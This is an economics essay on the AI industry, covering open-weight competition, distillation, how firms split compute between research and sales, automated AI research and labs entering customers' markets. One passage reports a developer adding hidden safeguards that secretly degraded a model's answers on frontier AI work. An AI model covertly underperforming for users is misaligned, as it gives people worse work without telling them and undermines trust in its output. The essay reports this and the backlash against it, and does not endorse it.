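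The gap also depends on the kind of work. In hacking and cyber defence, open-weight models are six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open models were level or ahead in designing websites, but that closed models were clearly ahead in professional knowledge work. Claude Fable 5's rating there was 92 points above Kimi K3's, which on the usual scale means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The price cap is therefore tighter for some jobs than for others. In the earlier example, customers spent $5 fixing mistakes, but that cost might be zero for a simple web page and several hundred dollars for a legal opinion.

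### Rivals that copy the answers

Distillation may be one reason the followers stay so close. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3.

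Copying hurts the original developer because it lowers a rival's costs. If a follower can make a good enough copy for $50 million, it can recover that from 50 million jobs at a profit of $1 each. If the original developer spent $1 billion, it would need a billion jobs at the same profit. Closing suspicious accounts makes copying harder, but can't fully prevent it while the model is on sale.

Distillation has limits. The Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that a model trained on a stronger model's answers learns what to do in situations the stronger model reached. A mistake of its own can put it in a situation its training examples never covered. If the chance of such a mistake is 1% at each step, the chance of at least one is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred, which makes long tasks much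 harder to copy than short ones.

Companies also train models by trial and error, which teaches the models to recover from their own mistakes. A rival can add this training after distilling, so the need for it probably slows copying more than it prevents it. Sellers can also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is more useful to a copier than the final answer. Taboga considers the strength of these defences an open question.

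### Why customers still pay more

Buyers care about more than benchmark scores and price, or closed models would already have lost most of their customers. Taboga reports that between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models very easily, and cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models. The open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance.

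Some buyers were paying for the last 10%, and others for things that model weights alone don't provide. A bank may want a supplier that promises to protect its data and that it can sue if something goes wrong. A programming team may have spent months connecting one company's tools to its own systems. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that two models with the same test scores can respond differently to the same instructions. A customer that switches may therefore have to rewrite and retest its software.

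A survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData supports this. Only 17% named poor model performance as a main difficulty with open models, while 27% named infrastructure costs. Open models were also 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to end up in a finished product.

These advantages don't keep every customer. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The closed models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, counting those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% by July 2026. Their traffic there grew nearly fortyfold over that time, but total traffic grew much faster.

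However, those four companies' share of revenue may be much larger than their 23% share of tokens. If average prices from 2025 still applied, and everything else on OpenRouter sold at the open-model price, they would collect about 70% of the money. This is a rough estimate, and OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch, so closed sellers probably do better elsewhere. Closed sellers also depend heavily on a few large buyers, who can bargain hard. Patience cites a report that two customers provided about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

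Better AI would make some kinds of switching easier. A capable enough model could rewrite a customer's software to work with a rival's model, run the tests and fix whatever broke, perhaps overnight. Trust and legal responsibility should remain obstacles to switching for longer, because they depend on the supplier's record and its willingness to pay for mistakes.

### Scarce chips and the people who own them

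A price cut wins customers only if the seller has enough chips to serve them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and within days had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first list-price rise for an open model. While chips are scarce, sellers have less reason to undercut each other, and the cap that open-weight models put on prices rises with the cost of running them.

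Much of that extra money goes to the chip industry. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had revenue of $82 billion in the quarter ending in April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, more than half its revenue for those months. That figure includes research as well as serving customers. Gertz and Kilcrease observe that chip companies have already found a profitable business in AI, while model companies are still looking for one.

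Investors' reactions to new Chinese models suggest who they think will lose. When DeepSeek-R1, which was reportedly very cheap to train, appeared in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Kimi K3 was more expensive to use, costing about 43% as much as Fable 5 on the same set of tests. After its release, shares in two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell 35% and 17%, but Nvidia's fell less than 5%.

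Taboga's explanation is that Kimi K3 mainly threatened companies that had little to sell besides a similar model. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large businesses elsewhere, barely moved. Other news, including a renewed conflict between the United States and Iran, was also affecting share prices, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Who would still sell, and who would pay for the next model

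Low margins wouldn't stop companies from selling AI. If a job costs $2 to run and sells for $3, a company that refuses the sale gives up a dollar and still doesn't recover the money it spent on training. Lower prices would also put AI into many more workplaces, so deployment could easily grow rapidly even as profits collapse.

The sellers might change, though, to companies that make their money from other products. A cloud company can offer an open-weight model almost at cost and earn its money by renting out the chips, much as Microsoft and Amazon built profitable cloud services around free programs such as Linux. In October 2026, Meta published the weights of one strong model three days after launching another that it meant to sell. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either, which it can afford because it sells advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have less income from other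 businesses, which gives them a strong reason to move into finished products.

Companies would find it harder to pay for training their next models. They would have to keep spending on research, because open-weight rivals would match their existing models within months. If a company's margin no longer covered that spending, investors would have to fund the rest in the hope that a later model would earn more. If investors lost patience, some frontier companies would merge or drop out. Those that remained would face less competition and could raise their prices again, at least for work that open-weight models couldn't do well.

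For this reason, several independent companies are unlikely to keep training frontier models and selling them at cost for many years. There would probably be fewer companies, or most would belong to larger groups that could pay for research out of other income. An independent company with thin margins would also have good reason to consider whether it could earn more by using its chips for something other than serving customers.

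## When is computing power worth more in a firm's own research than on sale?

A chip can't run the company's experiments while it is serving customers, so selling its time has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use the company could make of that time. If an hour on a chip brings in $3 from customers but would be worth $5 in research, selling that hour leaves the company $2 worse off than using it for research, even though its accounts will show a sale and perhaps a profit.

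### How Microsoft shares out its chips

In his 2026 Stratechery essay *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson distinguishes opportunity cost from marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit of a product. A factory has to buy more materials for every extra widget, but running an AI chip adds almost no expense because the electricity costs far less than the chip. Owners will therefore run their chips all the time, and their main decision is what to run on them.

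When Microsoft was short of chips, it had to choose between using them itself and renting them to customers. It gives new chips first to its own products, such as its Copilot assistants for office work and programming, and then to research and development. Customers of Azure, its cloud business, get what remains. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gave this as the reason Azure had grown more slowly than investors expected. She said Azure's growth would have been above 40% if Microsoft had given Azure all the chips that came online over two quarters. Thompson reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, justified the choice by the higher margins and longer-term value of the company's own products.

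Microsoft was mostly choosing between two groups of paying customers, and it kept selling to both. Its decision shows that a company will turn away profitable business for something better, but it is weak evidence that a company would stop selling.

Thompson thinks Anthropic faced a similar problem with Mythos Preview, which it first offered only to a limited group of organisations. Anthropic said it limited access because of the model's hacking ability. Thompson accepts that the danger may be real, but notes that Anthropic was already short of compute for its existing models. Flat-fee subscribers would have made the shortage worse, since they pay nothing extra for heavy use. By June, Anthropic was selling a newer model, Fable 5, to the general public, so the shortage can explain a delay of a few months at most.

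### A company with 100 units of compute

A simple model shows when a company would move chips from customers to research. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and earns $3 for each unit it uses to serve customers. It runs its most promising experiments first, so each additional unit it uses for research is worth less than the one before. If the c-th unit is worth 10 − 0.1c dollars, the 10th is worth $9, the 50th $5 and the 90th $1.

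The company should add units to research until the next one would be worth less than the $3 it could earn from a customer. Setting 10 − 0.1c equal to 3 gives c = 70, so the company keeps 70 units and sells 30. Research is then worth about $450 and sales bring in $90, for a total of about $540. Keeping all 100 units would be worth about $495, and selling them all would bring in $300.

Now suppose the company develops a much more capable model. If the prices customers will pay and the value of research both double, the company solves 20 − 0.2c = 6 and again keeps 70 units. If research doubles in value but customers still pay $3, it solves 20 − 0.2c = 3 and keeps 85.

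| Change | Units kept | Units sold | Sales revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 | 30 | $90 |
| Both values double | 70 | 30 | $180 |
| Only research value doubles | 85 | 15 | $45 |
| Only the customer price doubles | 40 | 60 | $360 |

More generally, if research becomes k times as valuable and customers pay m times as much, the company sells 30 × m/k units. A model that made both uses a thousand times as valuable would not change the split. With a much weaker model, the company could still move chips from customers to research if the model were unusually good at AI research and only slightly better at everything else. The split depends on the value of research relative to sales, so we can't predict whether a company will sell a model just from knowing that it is far beyond human ability.

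A company might also raise its prices when research becomes more valuable. In the case where only research doubles in value, selling to a customer willing to pay $6 could still be worth more than the 71st unit of research. Customers who pay little would lose access first. At OpenAI, those would be the people who use ChatGPT for free. Thompson argues that serving this huge audience already has a high opportunity cost, because OpenAI could sell the same compute to businesses.

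The company also has to pay for its compute. Suppose the 100 units cost $100. At the starting point, sales bring in $90 and investors cover the other $10. If only research doubles in value, revenue falls to $45 and investors have to cover $55. The research may be worth far more than that, but its value comes later, through better models, while the data centre's owner wants to be paid now. A company might therefore want to keep 85 units for research but be unable to afford it.

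In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter article on the company's prospectus. Investors paid the difference. By the second quarter of 2026 the figure had fallen to 48 cents, although third-quarter totals in Sacra's *Anthropic* imply a rise to 58 cents. Anthropic's sales now cover its entire compute bill, including the part that goes to research.

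Investors will also back research with no large business behind it, but on a much smaller scale. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that wants to build a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", raised $650 million, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. That would pay for about six days of compute at the rate Anthropic was spending in the third quarter of 2026.

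The model also assumes that the company can't get more compute. If it could rent any number of units at $1 each, it would use 90 for research and rent more for every customer willing to pay over $1. Research and sales compete for compute only when chips or money are scarce, as chips were in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of the year.

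### Research that speeds up later research

AI companies have always used compute for research. Automated AI research could make that compute much more valuable, because improvements build on each other.

Anthropic explained this to investors in a November 2026 video, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed. Co-founder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a company train an equally good model with less compute. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of compute do the work of 100. A second fourfold multiplier would bring the total to sixteenfold if the two worked independently.

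A unit of compute that serves a customer earns its $3 once. Suppose a company instead uses ten units for research and finds a method that makes training 10% more efficient. If it trains with 100 units a year, it gains the equivalent of ten extra units every year, and once it trains with 1,000, it gains 100. Brown expects Claude eventually to find such methods by itself, so that the number of multipliers grows "faster and faster". He was speaking to potential investors, so his forecast needs checking against what the models have done so far.

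Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models rewrite a small training program to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speed-ups depend heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, so they don't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster.

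Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem about how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

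Choosing what to do next is harder for the models. Anthropic studied 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models suggested a better one only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that AI can already carry out a lot of research cheaply, but that people still make many of the decisions about which research is worth doing.

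The compute that AI agents use to think is still a small part of the total. Willison describes a chart, published by OpenAI in September, that shows the median OpenAI researcher using about $600 of coding agents a day by late August, up from almost nothing in February. If 1,000 researchers each used that much every day, the total would be about $220 million a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. So far, experiments and training probably take far more compute away from customers than the agents' thinking does, although spending on agents per researcher roughly quadrupled between July and late August.

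Research is also worth more inside the company if it gives the company a head start. Selling a model that is good at AI research would give rivals the same help and remove some of that advantage. Anthropic tried to avoid this when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. It added hidden safeguards that made the model less useful for developing frontier AI, and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were outraged that they might get worse answers without knowing it, and Anthropic backed down.

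Some critics objected to the advantage itself. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow self-improving AI, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and give everyone else access. Anthropic was proposing nearly the opposite. If its estimate of affected traffic was right, a company could keep a model's most strategically valuable use for itself and still sell almost everything else the model does. That counts against the idea that automated research must end sales, though the reaction to Fable 5 suggests customers would resist hidden limits.

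### What holds automated research back

When part of a job stays slow, it limits how much speeding up the rest can help. Suppose AI does 80% of the work of developing a model ten times as fast as people did, and people do the other 20% at their old speed. The whole job then takes 28% as long as before, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI's share took no time, the job would be only five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

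At Anthropic, human review has already become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. The company now also has an automated reviewer examine proposed changes. It estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which still leaves many mistakes for people to find.

Some experiments are slow for reasons that more chips can't fix. If a training run takes two months and researchers need its result to design the next one, the two runs will take at least four months. Extra chips let the company test other ideas at the same time, but those are likely to be less promising.

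Good ideas may also become harder to find. If the value of research in the simple model fell twice as fast, so that the c-th unit was worth 10 − 0.2c dollars, the company would keep only 35 units and sell 65. Anthropic accepts that the trends it describes could flatten in this way, but says it has not yet seen any flatten.

A shortage of chips slows research, but it can also make each chip more valuable to researchers. Suppose a company has 100 good ideas and enough chips to test all of them. More chips would add little. If AI then produces 10,000 good ideas, the company can no longer test them all, and it has a strong reason to move some chips from serving customers to research. Erdil and Barnett's argument that experiments limit AI research is therefore a reason to expect slower progress, but not necessarily to expect companies to keep selling compute.

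Anthropic describes an extreme case in which research is fully automated and the pace of progress depends almost entirely on compute and how efficiently AI systems use it. A company in that position could probably find a research use for any chip it owned.

People who work on AI disagree about how close this is. Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes several people who were less convinced, including the policy researcher Miles Brundage and Barnett, who pointed to "data and compute bottlenecks". The article also notes a large gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that could manage the whole process. This fits Anthropic's finding that its models are better at running experiments than at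 choosing them.

### Do models need customers to learn from?

Selling access can help a company improve its model as well as earn money. The company's staff can test a model only on problems they know about. Suppose a model has studied hospital management but has never arranged for a patient to go home. It might produce an excellent plan that fails because the local pharmacy closes at five, or because the patient's daughter has the only key to the house. Hospital staff would notice, correct the plan and find out whether the new one worked. If the company can train the model on those corrections, each customer supplies lessons that would be difficult to invent in a laboratory.

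This makes each sale worth more than its revenue. If the company in the simple model also learns something worth $1 from each unit it sells, a sale is worth $4 in total. The company then keeps 60 units and sells 40.

However, a company may not need many customers to learn most of what they can teach. If the first 10,000 hospital discharges reveal nearly all the common problems, the next million add little. A company could work with a few hospitals, hire experienced staff to test the model, or sell an older model and learn from that. Although the general public had no access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's early partners used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws within weeks. That was enough to show that repairing the flaws had become slower than finding them.

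The company can also use its model itself. Sacra reports that Anthropic tests Claude in its own life-sciences laboratory and has a 15-person chip team that uses Claude for engineering and design. Such projects cover only a few occupations, but a company with a very capable model could start more.

The argument that a company needs customers is weakest for AI research, the work that would most tempt it to keep its computing power for itself. The company's own staff do that work all day, and they can see which of the model's suggestions succeed. Anthropic, for example, used records of its own researchers' sessions for its test of choosing the next step.

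### How sales pay for later research

The chips a company uses for research can't serve customers at the same time, but revenue from customers helps it get more chips next year. Suppose Companies A and B each start with 100 units of compute. A unit costs $1 a year and earns $3 if it is used to serve customers. Neither company has investors, so each spends all its revenue on compute for the following year. Company A always keeps 70% of its compute for research, and Company B always keeps half.

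| | Company A: research units | Company B: research units |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 70 | 50 |
| Year 2 | 63 | 75 |
| Year 3 | 57 | 113 |

Company A does more research at first, but its $90 of revenue pays for only 90 units in the second year, while Company B's $150 pays for 150. By the third year, Company B is doing about twice as much research as Company A and has far more customers.

Company B would do less well if it had to cut its prices to find so many buyers. Company A could be right to keep more compute if an important discovery is close. Twenty extra units in the first year might be worth more than 50 extra units two years later if they let Company A automate its research first. Investors could also change the outcome by giving Company A the money it didn't earn from customers.

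Lenders and investors supply money well ahead of revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* notes that Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing connected with the company's expansion and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. But borrowing on that scale would presumably be much harder without customers, since lenders need some reason to expect repayment.

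A company can rent out computing power now and keep the option of using it for research later. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026), while SpaceX trains its own model, Grok 5, on other chips. Epoch AI estimates that the rented capacity includes about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a measure based on Nvidia's H100 chip. That was nearly half of what xAI, SpaceX's AI developer, had at the end of 2025. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can take the chips back if using them for research becomes worth more than the rent.

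Anthropic is in the same position as Azure's customers, because it rents most of its compute from companies that also make AI products. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Partly to reduce this risk, Anthropic has started leasing data centres through other partners, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. If automated research became much more valuable, a company that rents its chips might lose them to its supplier's research before it had decided how to divide them between its own research and its customers.

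For now, the largest AI developers can also take compute from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and systems that recommend videos or advertisements. The two companies can outbid some of these users, which lets them expand research and sales at the same time.

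That can't continue for very long. If two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and increase theirs fourfold each year while the total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world produced new chips. A large increase in research would then be more likely to take compute away from their own customers.

### How companies divide their compute today

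AI companies publish few figures on how they use their compute, and estimates usually count experiments together with the training of finished models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (September 2026) has the most careful estimates for 2025.

| Company | Period | Estimated use of compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half for research and training, measured by spending |
| Anthropic | 2025 | More than half for research and training, measured by spending |
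| Google | 2025 | About half for its cloud business; 32% to 67% for Google DeepMind, including use of its models |
| Meta | 2025 | Roughly half for its frontier AI laboratory, but anything from 33% to 80% is plausible |

OpenAI's half came to about $8 billion. The two Google figures overlap, because businesses often use Google DeepMind's models through Google's cloud. The Meta figure is little more than an informed guess. Meta uses most of its other AI compute to recommend content and advertisements to its users, so its researchers compete for chips mainly with a very profitable advertising business.

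More recent figures for Anthropic are hard to reconcile. For the first half of 2026, Kahn's figures for R&D and customer computing add up to $12.1 billion, but Sacra's totals imply that Anthropic spent only about $8.9 billion on all compute and infrastructure. The R&D figure may include salaries and other costs. If Kahn's $2.4 billion for customers is right, serving them took a little over a quarter of the $8.9 billion.

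A company can increase the share of its compute that goes to research and still serve more customers if its total compute grows fast enough. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from about 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If OpenAI had raised its research share from 50% to 75% over that year, its compute for customers would still have more than doubled.

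### "Closing the loop" in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic uses "closing the loop" to mean the point at which AI agents can build and train new models themselves, so that each version of Claude improves the next. Mowshowitz (2026) calls this the company's core business plan in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the October prospectus. He reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop.

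This is consistent with Anthropic continuing to sell Claude. If customers leave whenever a rival has a better model, much of the value of research comes from keeping them. In the simple model, the $10 the company gets from its best research might come largely from later sales. Based on the prospectus, Anthropic has a strong reason to put compute into automated research, but it would also need revenue to pay for that compute.

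The plan could still change how Anthropic divides its chips. If Anthropic closed the loop, research might become much more valuable within months, while many customers would need years to reorganise their work around the new models. Research would gain value relative to sales for a while, even if customers eventually benefited just as much. During that time, Anthropic could have good reason to delay new products or limit how much customers used them.

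Anthropic's November amendment clarified that the warning about dramatically faster progress concerned the company's next generation of models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had concluded that no existing model had crossed its threshold, though it was still evaluating the data. It also admitted that it had not noticed some past increases in its research speed when they happened. That admission is unlikely to impress investors, which weakens the sceptical view, mentioned in the report, that such statements help to sell shares.

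Anthropic also told investors that it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. It was considering changing its safety policy to ensure that people stay in control of the process. If people have to understand and approve the important steps, their time will limit how quickly automated research can use additional chips, leaving more chips for customers.

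## Would an AI firm compete with its customers instead of selling to them?

Besides doing research with a model it keeps from its customers, a company could use the model to do those customers' work, such as writing software or developing drugs, and sell the results. When a supplier moves into its customers' business, as a flour mill does by opening a bakery, economists call it vertical integration.

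AI companies have built their own products while selling models to the firms they compete with, just as a mill that opens a bakery can still sell flour to other bakers. Such a company will stop selling access to its model only if it decides that its products will do better when nobody else has the model.

Moving into a customer's business can be profitable even if the supplier is no better at the work. Suppose a job uses $2 of compute. An AI company charges a software start-up $10 for it, and the start-up charges its own users $20. If 100 people buy at that price, the AI company makes $800 and the start-up makes $1,000 before its other costs. If the AI company sold directly at $12, it might attract 250 people and make $2,500, which is more than the $1,800 the two firms made together. Users would also pay less, because the price would include one profit margin instead of two.

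### How much a lead is worth

The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz thinks an AI firm's choice between selling to customers and competing with them depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is (*When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, Big Technology, July 2026).

If one or two companies have a long lead, Kantrowitz expects them to sell access at a high price. Customers would have no comparable alternative, so these companies could collect much of the model's value without learning to run law firms and hospitals. If several companies have similar models, he expects the profit to come from products, because competition will have pushed down the price of access. A company that withheld its model would then gain little, since customers could get an equally good one elsewhere.

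Kantrowitz thinks withholding the best model is most tempting for a company with a narrow lead, which is how he described OpenAI and Anthropic. The company could use that model to build products that rivals can't match with older models. If all these companies will end up competing on products, it makes sense to start while the lead lasts.

This plan works only if the company's products stay competitive after other models catch up. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind. A company might build an excellent design tool in that time, but a large customer could take longer than that to approve the purchase. Kantrowitz also accepts that withholding models would probably destroy the company's API revenue, and he presents the plan as a possibility that people should stop ruling out.

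His claim about long leads is less certain than it looks, because a company with no close rival could charge a high price for access but could also take over its customers' markets with little resistance. Selling is the better choice only while customers contribute something the company can't easily replace.

### When the customer's expertise stops mattering

Suppose an AI company and a law firm can together do a task worth $100 to a client. The AI company gets $40 for the use of its model. The law firm gets the other $60 and spends $40 of it on lawyers. If the AI company did the task alone, it would make mistakes that a lawyer would have caught, so the client would pay only $60. The company would also spend $30 per task on insurance, licences, salespeople and other costs of entering the legal business. That would leave it with $30, which is less than the $40 it gets by selling access.

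Now suppose the model improves until its unaided work is worth $80. Working alone would leave the AI company $50, which is more than it gets for access. The law firm can still keep its access by offering more. It can afford up to $60 after paying its lawyers, and at $55 both firms would be better off than if they split up.

Once the AI's unaided work is worth $95 per task, the AI company can make $65 alone, which is more than the law firm can afford to pay it. The firm's lawyers cost $40 per task, but they add only $5 to the value of the work and save the AI company $30 in entry costs.

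| Situation | Most the AI company can get for access | What it can make alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided work worth $60 | $60 | $30 |
| Unaided work worth $80 | $60 | $50 |
| Unaided work worth $95 | $60 | $65 |
| Unaided work worth $95, and a rival sells an equal model for $10 | $10 | $15 |

The last row shows how much the first AI company's profit from competing depends on having no equally capable rival. If the law firm can buy the rival's model for $10, it can do work worth $100 at a cost of $50. To win the client, the first AI company has to charge less than $45 for work worth $95, which leaves it at most $15 after entry costs. If the rival starts doing legal work too, the two will push the price towards $30 and neither will make a profit.

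A customer that also held a licence the AI company couldn't get would be much harder to replace.

### An advantage that shrinks when others share it

Marcus Abramovitch's May 2026 essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* gives another reason to expect AI companies to run businesses of their own. He argues that they will struggle to earn enough from selling models that competitors can copy within 6 to 12 months. He thinks they could earn more in industries where being the only user of the best model is especially valuable.

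Abramovitch's main example is trading, in which he estimates that firms earn about $200 billion a year. He suggests that the total value of a trading advantage is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. If one firm could make $100 million a year from a better way of reading earnings reports, two firms would make $50 million between them, or $25 million each. If an AI company used the method and also sold it to one fund, its own trading profit would fall by $75 million a year and the fund would pay at most $25 million, so the company would lose at least $50 million a year by selling.

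The exact proportion is only a rule of thumb, but the same problem arises whenever sharing an advantage greatly reduces its total value. In most work, sharing doesn't have this effect. If one hospital uses AI to read scans, a second hospital still has scans to read, so an AI company can earn about twice as much by selling to both.

Even in trading, the AI company doesn't have to do the work itself. It could give one fund sole use of the method and negotiate for a share of the full $100 million. So Abramovitch's argument is a good reason to limit the number of users, but a weaker reason for the AI company to be the only user.

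The possible gains from trading are also limited. A company that captured a tenth of all trading revenue would make $20 billion a year, less than a third of Anthropic's annualised sales in the third quarter of 2026. It would want that money as well as its sales, and could probably have both by withholding only a model specialised for trading.

There is little public evidence that AI companies use their own models to trade. Abramovitch mentions rumours that Safe Superintelligence, an AI start-up, does so, but offers nothing to support them. DeepSeek did grow out of a trading firm, but it publishes the weights of its language models, so its owner apparently doesn't think that sharing them ruins its trading.

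### A closed fund and a shopping centre

Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm that trades using mathematical models, kept its best product, the Medallion fund, to itself. It closed the fund to new outside investors in 1993 and later returned the remaining outsiders' money. It also limits the fund's size, because larger trades would move prices against it. Outsiders can buy into other Renaissance funds, which have generally done much worse. In 2020 Medallion gained about 76%, while the firm's main fund for outsiders lost around a fifth.

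An AI company that did the same with its models would look, from the outside, like any other company with a healthy API business.

Owners of shopping centres and airports could open their own coffee shops, but they usually lease the space to chains that already know how to run them. The owner's valuable asset is the location, which it can charge for through the rent. Many leases also give the owner a share of the shop's sales, so it benefits from a busy café without running it. An AI company could similarly charge a percentage of what its customers earn with the model.

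The main difference between these cases is whether a second user makes the asset less valuable to the first. A shoe shop doesn't make a shopping centre less valuable to the bookshop next door, and may bring the bookshop customers. A second fund using Medallion's methods would make the same trades and reduce the profit on each. Most of what people buy from AI companies today is more like space in a shopping centre than like Medallion's methods.

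But this comparison, like the one with electricity companies, gets weaker as AI improves, because the owner no longer needs the tenants' skill.

### Coding and design tools

Programming is the field where AI companies have moved furthest into their customers' business. Cursor, a popular coding tool, was built largely on Anthropic's models and was one of Anthropic's best customers when the company launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. A year later, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal market shares. Claude Code has since overtaken both in revenue, as The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports, citing The Information.

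In February 2026 Anthropic added tools for legal and financial work, and shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell specialist services to those professions, fell sharply. Brookings considers the fall an overreaction, since most law firms will still want an outside supplier to check software they depend on. By June, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) had described Anthropic's industry tools as a threat to companies that build on its models.

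The launch of Claude Design caused a more personal dispute. The Information reported that Anthropic invited the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners, then expanded the product into a direct competitor shortly before release. Figma withdrew, and Anthropic's product chief left Figma's board. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said publicly that Anthropic had been "not consistently candid in their communications".

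Other AI companies have entered their customers' markets through acquisitions. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes a spree of acquisitions by OpenAI in coding, personal finance and health technology. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, bought Cursor and had renamed it Grok Build by early December, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (DevOps.com, December 2026).

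These companies have generally kept selling access to their models as they expanded into products, with exceptions for particular competitors. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models "to build a competing product or service", which could cover a coding or legal tool as well as a rival model. In 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up, after reports that OpenAI might buy the start-up. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic later blocked OpenAI, which had been using Claude to test GPT-5 before launch, and then xAI.

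Anthropic had a plausible reason to fear that OpenAI and xAI would use Claude to improve their own models. Its reason was less clear in Windsurf's case, because Anthropic was promoting Claude Code to the same programmers at the time.

### Drug discovery and the value of results

In October 2025 Anthropic said that it wanted to help scientists with their work, according to TipRanks' *Anthropic's Claude enters pharma labs as AI push speeds up drug work*. By contrast, Isomorphic Labs, a company related to Google DeepMind, develops its own drugs. Within a year, Anthropic was developing its own drugs as well as helping scientists. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed that the company had built a laboratory for physical experiments.

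Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes the company's work with six outside organisations and its own drug programmes, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Anthropic also bought Mithril Medicine, a biotechnology company that Cody Tranbarger ran alone. Using Claude for much of the administration, he hired 11 outside laboratories and took a possible treatment from idea to mouse tests in under 18 months, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* (2026). The early results were positive, but human trials will begin in late 2028 at the earliest.

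Mithril is a good example of AI lowering the cost of entering a business. Tranbarger didn't need a large staff because Claude did much of the office work and contract laboratories did the experiments. An AI company can hire the same laboratories. However, many treatments that work in mice fail in people, and Mithril had not reached the most expensive stage of drug development.

Anthropic's partners still supply things it lacks. Bristol Myers Squibb uses Claude to analyse its private data when planning clinical trials. Claude designed about 35,000 antibodies in roughly a month for Divergence Labs, which is working on food allergies. In early screening, three of them removed an allergy-causing molecule from immune cells better than the standard drug did. Claude worked almost unaided on the designs, but Divergence set the goal.

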